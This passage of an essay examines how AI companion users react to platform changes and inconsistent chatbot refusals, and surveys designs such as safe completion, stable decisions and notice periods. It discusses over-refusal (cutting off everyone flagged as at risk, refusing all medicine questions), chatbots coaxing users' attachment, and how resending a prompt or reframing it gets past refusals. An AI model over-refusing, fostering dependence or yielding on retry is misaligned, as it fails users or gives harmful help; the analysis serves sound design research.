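*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines many such changes for a common pattern. The researchers listed 30 changes made on 19 platforms between 2023 and 2026. For 19 of those changes, they analysed a total of 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after, using automatic classifiers to look for signs of distress in each text. To account for outside events, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

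After a typical change, the odds that a text expressed anxiety rose by 10 percent, stress by 6 percent and suicidal thoughts by 12 percent, though the range for suicidal thoughts includes no change. Stress then faded. On the scale of the statistical model (log-odds), the extra stress t days after a change was

0.056 − 0.0038t

which reaches zero after about 15 days. The estimate of the daily decline is imprecise, but it suggests a shock followed by adjustment.

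Distress rose more when a change removed or restricted something people had used to sustain the relationship. The odds of lonely language, for example, rose 35 percent more after these changes than after others. Do and colleagues classed ChatGPT's routing as one of these changes, although users could still open the app and talk. Forum users also expressed more loneliness when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations.

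The model treats each change as one break on a single date, so it can't capture warmth that repeatedly disappears and returns. Do and colleagues listed changes that left users some access to their companion only if there was also evidence of a negative reaction. The averages therefore describe changes that upset people, and routine updates probably cause less distress.

### What forum posts can't show

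People post more when they are upset, and that alone can produce much of the rise in negative posts. In the first Replika study, the forums went from about 93 posts a day to about 374. If 93 of the later posts had the same mix as before, about 23 of them would be negative, and 118 of the other 281 (42 percent) would have to be negative to reach the total of 141 negative posts a day. So the whole rise could come from people whom the change prompted to post, without any shift in mood among the regulars. Those people would still be upset, but the percentages can't be used to work out what share of all users they represent.

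The share of Replika users who grieved may be small. The posts came from 3,784 people, and De Freitas and colleagues put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, so roughly one user in 660 posted. Others may have grieved privately or deleted the app without posting.

Researchers' choices also affect the figures. The first study's daily counts imply that about 25 percent of posts were negative before the update, while the later study reports 13 percent. Both give about 38 percent afterwards, so the rise looks nearly twice as large in the later study, though both cover the same update.

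Private conversations give a different picture of companion use. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure storytelling. They found at least one sign of excessive emotional reliance in 63 percent of the histories but in only about 10 percent of the users' messages, and visible harm in 10.5 percent of the histories. People who donate their private chats are not typical users either, but they did not enter the sample by complaining about an update.

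Even with a perfect sample of grieving users, researchers could not conclude that inconsistency had caused their attachment. People also grieve for reliable friends, and participants in the month-long British trial became sadder to part from chatbots whose warmth stayed the same.

Researchers could compare users who lost the same companion on the same day, testing whether those who had often received unpredictable refusals grieved more than those who had seldom been refused. They would need to control for how long and how heavily each person had used the app. Donated chats could provide this history, which forum posts lack.

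Replika's users also faced a fairly consistent refusal after the change. In learning terms, they went from being rewarded nearly every time to not at all, so they should have stopped asking sooner than people used to occasional success. The negative posts continued for most of a month, but these were complaints to other users, which can continue long after someone has stopped asking the chatbot.

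### Whom users blame

Many users who lose a companion's warmth don't blame the companion. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) searched 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums for accounts of endings and disruptions, and read about 800 closely. Many posters saw the companion as separate from the company and the model that ran it. After a safety update, they described it as intact but "trapped behind the Safety Layer". One wrote that attempts to discuss important things kept "rerouting to the Safety model", and another described watching "as they tear my companion apart piece by piece".

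Users who believe the company is holding their companion captive can be furious with the company without loving the companion less, because they don't think the companion has rejected them. Trust depends heavily on the motives people see behind a refusal, and these users attribute the bad motive to the company. A spouse's coldness is harder to blame on someone else, because it usually comes from the spouse.

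Blaming the company also weakens the comparison with anxious attachment, in which people doubt whether the other person cares. A user who blames the company may not doubt that the chatbot cares, but may fear that the next update will change it.

According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, users who thought the companion itself had changed tended to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over, as did many who had chosen to end it themselves. Those who saw the companion as a captive tried to free it by moving old conversations to other services, rewriting their instructions, or asking how to get round the restrictions. One user kept loading saved conversations into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000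 Reddit posts and comments, also found that users try to preserve the relationship by steering their companions with written instructions.

This is the closest the forum studies come to showing the compulsive retrying that the slot-machine comparison predicts. But the link between hope and retrying partly results from the study's method. Poonsiriwong and colleagues often had to treat a request for a fix as evidence that the writer believed the loss was reversible, so the people classed as hopeful were bound to overlap with those who kept trying. They also did not count how many users behaved this way.

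Users' hope that a companion would return was sometimes justified. Luka restored the old Replikas for earlier users after seven weeks of protest, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers soon after first withdrawing it in August 2025. Protest failed when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. These users had learned that complaining to a company sometimes works, but this intermittent reinforcement of complaining doesn't explain why they loved the companion in the first place.

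Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes how hard it can be to accept a final loss. OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but people with AI companions found that these models communicated differently, and some were in mourning. One interviewee, a 45-year-old mother who considers herself married to her companion, was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

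Warmth that comes and goes could therefore prolong an attachment in a way that the slot machine and infant examples don't cover. When GPT-4o's familiar voice returned after a routed reply, a user could take it as proof that the companion was still there and worth waiting for, which a permanent change would not provide. Nobody has tested this idea, and it applies only to people who already believe there is a companion behind the software. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a single product would conclude that its quality varies from day to day.

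## Designing consistent refusals

Companies have reasons to make refusals more predictable whether or not unpredictable ones strengthen attachment. When refusals are unpredictable, a user with something painful to say can't tell how the chatbot will respond, and someone with a harmful request can resend it until the chatbot complies. Several measures could help, though researchers have tested most of them only on models, not on users.

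### What should stay the same

Refusals can be consistent in their decision, stated reason and tone. Resending or rewording a request shouldn't change the decision, but a new fact that alters the risk may. The stated reason should also stay the same. If a chatbot cites the company's rules on Monday and a lack of ability on Tuesday, the user can't learn the rule, even if both requests were refused.

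Tone, however, doesn't need to follow the decision. A chatbot has to treat a request for company differently from a request for a dangerous dose, but it can be equally respectful and attentive. If the chatbot refuses the bereaved woman in its usual warm tone, she can tell that the refusal is about her request, but if the warmth disappears too, she may conclude that she has done something wrong.

Experiments support part of this argument. People who rated single replies disliked bare refusals most and preferred refusals that gave a reason or an alternative. The rest of the argument relies on analogies with animals that learn which signal means no food and with caregivers who respond consistently to a baby's signals. No experiment appears to have given some users a chatbot with a steady tone and others one with a changeable tone while keeping its decisions the same. A steady tone can also hide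 a refusal. One user had to work out for herself why a chatbot had gently changed the subject. A chatbot should therefore state the limit plainly, even when its tone is kind.

### Written policies

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a similar document for Claude, called a constitution. Both companies use these documents in training, and users can check a refusal against them.

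OpenAI (2025) explained that the October 2025 version of the Spec includes many specific defaults because a model that worked out the right behaviour from general principles each time would be "less predictable for people". A year later, the company partly moved away from this approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including harm minimisation and care. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the new version keeps firm safety boundaries and explains how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to interpret a request. By OpenAI's earlier reasoning, having fewer style rules may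 make the chatbot's tone harder to predict. Because of memory, two people who send the same message may also get different replies.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, favours judgement over rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but argues that they fail in situations nobody foresaw. Regardless of what an app's developer wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should point them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. The constitution also recommends imagining that a thousand different people have sent the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. Because the model usually can't tell which of the thousand is writing, this encourages consistency without a detailed rule.

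Neither document guarantees that a model will behave as described. OpenAI calls its Spec a target for model behaviour. It also lets app developers add their own restrictions, so the same model can refuse a request in one app and grant it in another without breaking the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. Refusals are most likely to be inconsistent in those cases. Few users will read a long policy, and nobody seems to have tested whether those who do are better at predicting refusals.

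### Safe completion

A model trained to judge whether a user means harm can respond inconsistently to requests for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and gave a one-sentence refusal to the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

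OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025 to deal with this problem. The training concentrates on whether the reply is safe, and less on what the user seems to intend. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In the next stage of training, each reply earns a reward of

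r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. If even that would be unsafe, the model can still earn more by offering a useful alternative than by refusing outright.

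Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers, who mostly knew no more about OpenAI's policies than an ordinary reader would, then judged replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the replies from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other version's reply more helpful in 30 percent.

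The mistakes also became less serious. Among unsafe replies to prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may not explain the whole improvement.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can refuse less bluntly without becoming less safe, although OpenAI was testing its own method. It is weaker evidence about consistency, because the researchers generated four replies to each prompt but their main results are averages, which don't show how often the four agreed. The model still has to judge intent in some cases, because the policy requires it to refuse even general information to someone who openly states a plan to cause harm.

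The tests covered illicit activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not emotional support. A chatbot can explain the general chemistry and leave out the recipe, but it is harder to identify the safe part of a conversation about grief. The scoring guide gives 2 points out of 4 to a reply that offers general wellbeing guidance without directly helping with the task. A chatbot that sent the bereaved woman a helpline number might earn those 2 points without giving her the conversation she wanted.

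*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the chatbot refuses. This would suit a company that wants to change only how its chatbot refuses.

### Giving reasons and stating limits early

A reason helps users predict the next refusal only if it states a limit they can recognise, such as "I don't advise people to change the dose of a prescribed medicine" rather than "I can't help with that". People tend to rate refusals more highly when they come with an explanation, though this effect weakens with repeated exposure. The main risk is giving a false reason. If a separate filter blocked the request, the model may not have access to the cause, and users would learn a rule that doesn't exist from an invented explanation. A very exact reason also shows people with harmful intentions how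 to change their request.

Users would benefit most from knowing about a limit before they confide in the chatbot. One user told Tang and colleagues that newspaper articles had led him to think of ChatGPT as perhaps a friend, and that everyone he knew had described wonderful conversations with it. Mental health professionals in the study warned that such expectations may exceed what chatbots can provide. Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early and in some detail.

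Ni and Yang propose a procedure called the Compassionate Completion Standard, in which the chatbot explains at the start that it has safety rules. If a risky subject comes up, the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, explains which rule applies, offers two to four safe options and helps plan the next step. It also takes responsibility for the refusal with lines such as "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Ni and Yang based the procedure on counselling practice and present it as a hypothesis. There is no evidence yet that it works better than a short, kind refusal.

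Some of Ni and Yang's suggested wording could also encourage attachment. One line refers to what is "safe for both of us", as if the chatbot could be in danger too. Another tells users what they can keep working on when they come back. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues list similar behaviour, such as appearing to need care and coaxing users to return, among the ways chatbots exploit people's social instincts. Ni and Yang aim to protect users, but a user may respond to their wording as they would to wording meant to exploit them.

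An early warning about safety rules may also keep someone who has finally found the courage to mention self-harm from doing so. A vague warning would put people off without helping them predict how the chatbot will respond, so it should state which subjects the chatbot will discuss and what it will do if a message suggests the user is at risk.

### Keeping a decision when the user retries

If a chatbot makes a new decision each time a user resends a message, retrying can get past a refusal. Among harmful requests that one of Larsen's models complied with at least once, the median number of attempts needed was two, and about 69 percent took no more than five. A stable decision would therefore improve security as well as predictability.

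Larsen recommends lower temperatures for sensitive uses and voting for important decisions. In a vote, the system generates several draft decisions and follows the majority. This helps less than one might expect with borderline requests. Suppose a model refuses a request 70 percent of the time. Two separate replies will then differ in

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent

of cases. If each decision is a majority vote of five, the refusal rate rises to about 84 percent, but two decisions will still differ 27 percent of the time. For a request that the model refuses exactly half the time, voting makes no difference at all.

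A simpler solution is to store the chatbot's first decision to answer or refuse, and reuse it whenever the user resends the message or asks for a new reply, though the wording could still vary. This would make a mistaken refusal permanent, so the chatbot should reconsider when the user adds a relevant fact. For example, a nurse might explain that she is checking a hospital chart, although the chatbot couldn't confirm this. Companies would also have to decide how long to keep a decision, and whether to apply it when the user rewords the request.

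### Testing each prompt many times

Companies can test for inconsistent refusals before they release a model. Larsen tested how well a few replies from Llama 3.1 8B predicted the most common outcome across all 20 replies to the same prompt. One reply matched it 92.5 percent of the time, three replies 95.1 percent and ten replies 97.8 percent. Larsen therefore recommends at least three replies per prompt for ordinary tests and ten or more for release decisions.

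A company needs more test replies to show that a model responds to a message consistently than to find its usual response. If a model refuses a message 90 percent of the time, a test of ten replies will miss the inconsistency 35 percent of the time, because all ten will be refusals. With 30 replies, the chance of missing it falls to 4 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a user trying to tell whether a run of refusals is bad luck or a new rule.

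Refusals also depend on wording, earlier messages, personas and filters, so repeating one prompt isn't enough. A fuller test would phrase each request several ways, place it at the start and end of long conversations, and run it through the finished app with its filters on. Ten phrasings in five settings with 30 replies each come to 1,500 replies for a single request, so companies would have to reserve such tests for a small set of important cases.

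*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. Compliance is a different problem from stability, because a model can break a policy consistently, or follow it in nine replies out of ten and break it in the tenth, surprising the user. Larsen suggests that companies publish a measure of stability, such as the Safety Stability Index, alongside the usual pass rates.

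### Notice before updates

OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o, 30 before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 before retiring o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. GPT-4o's users, who were the most visibly attached, had the shortest notice. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 December 2026 with 30 days' notice, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements.

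Companies usually change a chatbot's tone without a waiting period. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it made the same model more measured. Two updates in March changed the tone of its successor. Users can choose a base style and adjust the warmth in their settings, but the company can still change how the model applies those settings.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old version until they reached their message limit, when ChatGPT could move them to the changed one. The heaviest users could therefore notice a cooler tone partway through a long conversation. An on-screen message explaining the switch would at least let them anticipate the change.

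Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a model classified as relevant to teenagers. Platform changes and interruptions, among other things, affected users' sense of control over their relationships with AI companions. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent grief. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control what the companion remembers, move their data elsewhere, and get both emotional and technical help with leaving.

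The evidence for advance notice comes mostly from such accounts. Forum users expressed more loneliness after changes when the company offered no practical help, but nobody has randomly assigned attached users to different notice periods. Long notice might also give people more time to dread the loss or campaign against it. Some changes are too urgent for advance notice. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. When a safety fix is urgent, a company can explain the change on the day and tell users whether it is temporary.

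### One request under three policies

Suppose the bereaved woman writes late one night that she has taken one of her prescribed sleeping tablets but still can't sleep, and asks whether she can take another. She probably just wants to sleep, but a second tablet could be dangerous, and the chatbot doesn't know what else she has taken or how she is feeling.

| Policy | The reply | What happens if she asks again | What she can learn |
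|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusal | Either advice about a second tablet or a curt refusal, with equal chances | The chances are the same | Asking again often works |
| Firm refusal with a reason | The chatbot doesn't advise on changing doses, and a pharmacist can | The same refusal and reason | Where the limit is, and whom to ask |
| Partial help in a steady tone | She shouldn't take more than prescribed without checking with a pharmacist or doctor, but the chatbot will help her get through the night and talk about her father | The same limit and the same tone | The limit applies to the dose, and she can mention the tablets without losing the conversation |

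If a chatbot refuses at random half the time, a user has an 87.5 percent chance of getting advice within three attempts. She may come to see refusals as a nuisance and dismiss even one that should have warned her. When she does get an answer, she has no reason to think it is safer than the earlier refusal.

For a question about dosage, the firm refusal is much better than the random policy because she learns the rule in one attempt. But if the refusal also ends the conversation, she may learn not to mention the tablets next time, as one would expect from attachment research, and then the chatbot can't warn her about them.

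Partial help avoids this problem and is probably the best of the three for her. It also gives her the most reason to come back, because she has found somewhere to talk at an hour when her friends are asleep. Whether that is good for her depends on what other support she has. The chatbot could ask if there is someone she could ring in the morning, and help her work out what to tell them.

These are predictions from the research, not results. An experiment comparing the three policies in their current form couldn't isolate the effect of predictability, because the policies also differ in tone and in how much help the chatbot gives.

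### Context and over-refusal

If the woman's next message hints that she might take all the tablets, repeating the rule about doses would be consistent but badly wrong. The chatbot should ask directly whether she is thinking of suicide, help her reach a crisis line or emergency services, and encourage her to put the tablets out of reach and contact someone who can be with her. Its tone can stay the same, but its decision should change with the facts, as a good caregiver's would.

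Context is harder to handle when the user can't see it, as with ChatGPT's notes about earlier warning signs. Acting on such a note could save a life, but it makes the refusal look arbitrary. Explaining that an earlier conversation caused concern would make the refusal easier to understand, though some people would be unsettled to learn that the chatbot had kept a record.

Treating every sad message as an emergency, regardless of context, would also harm people. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about a million of the 700 million weekly users in July 2025. Suppose a detector recognised 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 1 million people correctly and 7 million by mistake. If the chatbot gave all 8 million a helpline number and refused to talk further, most of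 the people it cut off would not have been suicidal.

A chatbot can also be consistent in applying a bad rule. One that refuses every question about medicines has a flip rate of zero, but a pharmacy student would be better off with one that answers half the time. Companies therefore need to measure over-refusal as well as stability. Larsen's results suggest that the two goals need not conflict. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models although it refused the least, 78.5 percent of harmful requests, while Qwen3 8B refused 92.5 percent and was among the least stable. These results show that a model needn't refuse more to be more consistent, although four small models are too few to establish a general rule.

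### Steady warmth and user satisfaction

Removing every unpredictable refusal from a warm chatbot might increase users' attachment to it, since people in the month-long British trial became attached to chatbots whose warmth was fixed. But a chatbot can keep a steady tone, listen carefully and speak kindly without professing love or claiming to miss the user.

Hiniker and colleagues would go further and design for attachment only when it serves a specific, clearly stated goal of the user's. They also propose banning companies from optimising chatbots for engagement. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. These rules could themselves make the chatbot seem cold at sensitive moments, but the change in tone would be smaller if the chatbot were more reserved from the first day.

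Designers can't decide how warm or strict a chatbot should be from user satisfaction alone. One experiment found that people may prefer even a false answer to a refusal. Someone who badly wants a second tablet may give the highest rating to the reply that tells her to take it. The reviewers in OpenAI's study of safe completion avoided part of this problem because they were judging other people's requests and could weigh the risks. But they had nothing at stake, so their ratings can't measure how a reply feels to the person who asked.

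Companies could instead ask users some days later whether they found help and whether the chatbot did what they expected. They could also ask clinicians to judge a sample of replies. A rise in complaints after a policy change would still be worth investigating, since the chatbot's tone might be curt or its stated reason badly chosen even when the decision was right.

### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to crisis services. It also requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on crisis referrals and requires companies to publish details of their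 procedure. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

Neither state requires the chatbot to stop talking to someone who mentions suicide. The company therefore chose the curt reply the woman received on Tuesday. Its chatbot could have given her the helpline number and kept talking.

Timed reminders are easy to predict, so they interrupt the user without resembling a random refusal. Crisis referrals are less predictable because they depend on each company's method of detecting risk. Publishing the procedure, as California requires, could help users know what to expect if companies describe it clearly. But the threat of lawsuits may encourage companies to treat more messages as emergencies, which would make refusals more frequent and, if the detector is unreliable, perhaps more erratic.

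China's rules on humanlike AI services go further, at least in the draft its internet regulator published in December 2025. It required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. This might bring help faster than a helpline number, but the user would suddenly be talking to someone else and would lose privacy. Other parts of the draft would make the service more predictable, including a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and notice before a company withdraws a feature.

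An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. It is unclear whether the clause would have covered a chatbot that grants a request on one attempt and refuses it on the next, since the company may never have intended the answer as a reward.
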